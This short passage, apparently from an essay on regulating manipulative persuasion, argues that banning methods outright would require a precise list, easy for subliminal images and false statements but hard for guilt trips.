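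This arrangement would need a precise list of forbidden methods, because companies could no longer defend a method by showing that it was harmless. Subliminal images and false statements of fact would be fairly easy to list. Guilt trips would be harder to define, since a regulator would have to decide how much guilt is appropriate in a given situation.
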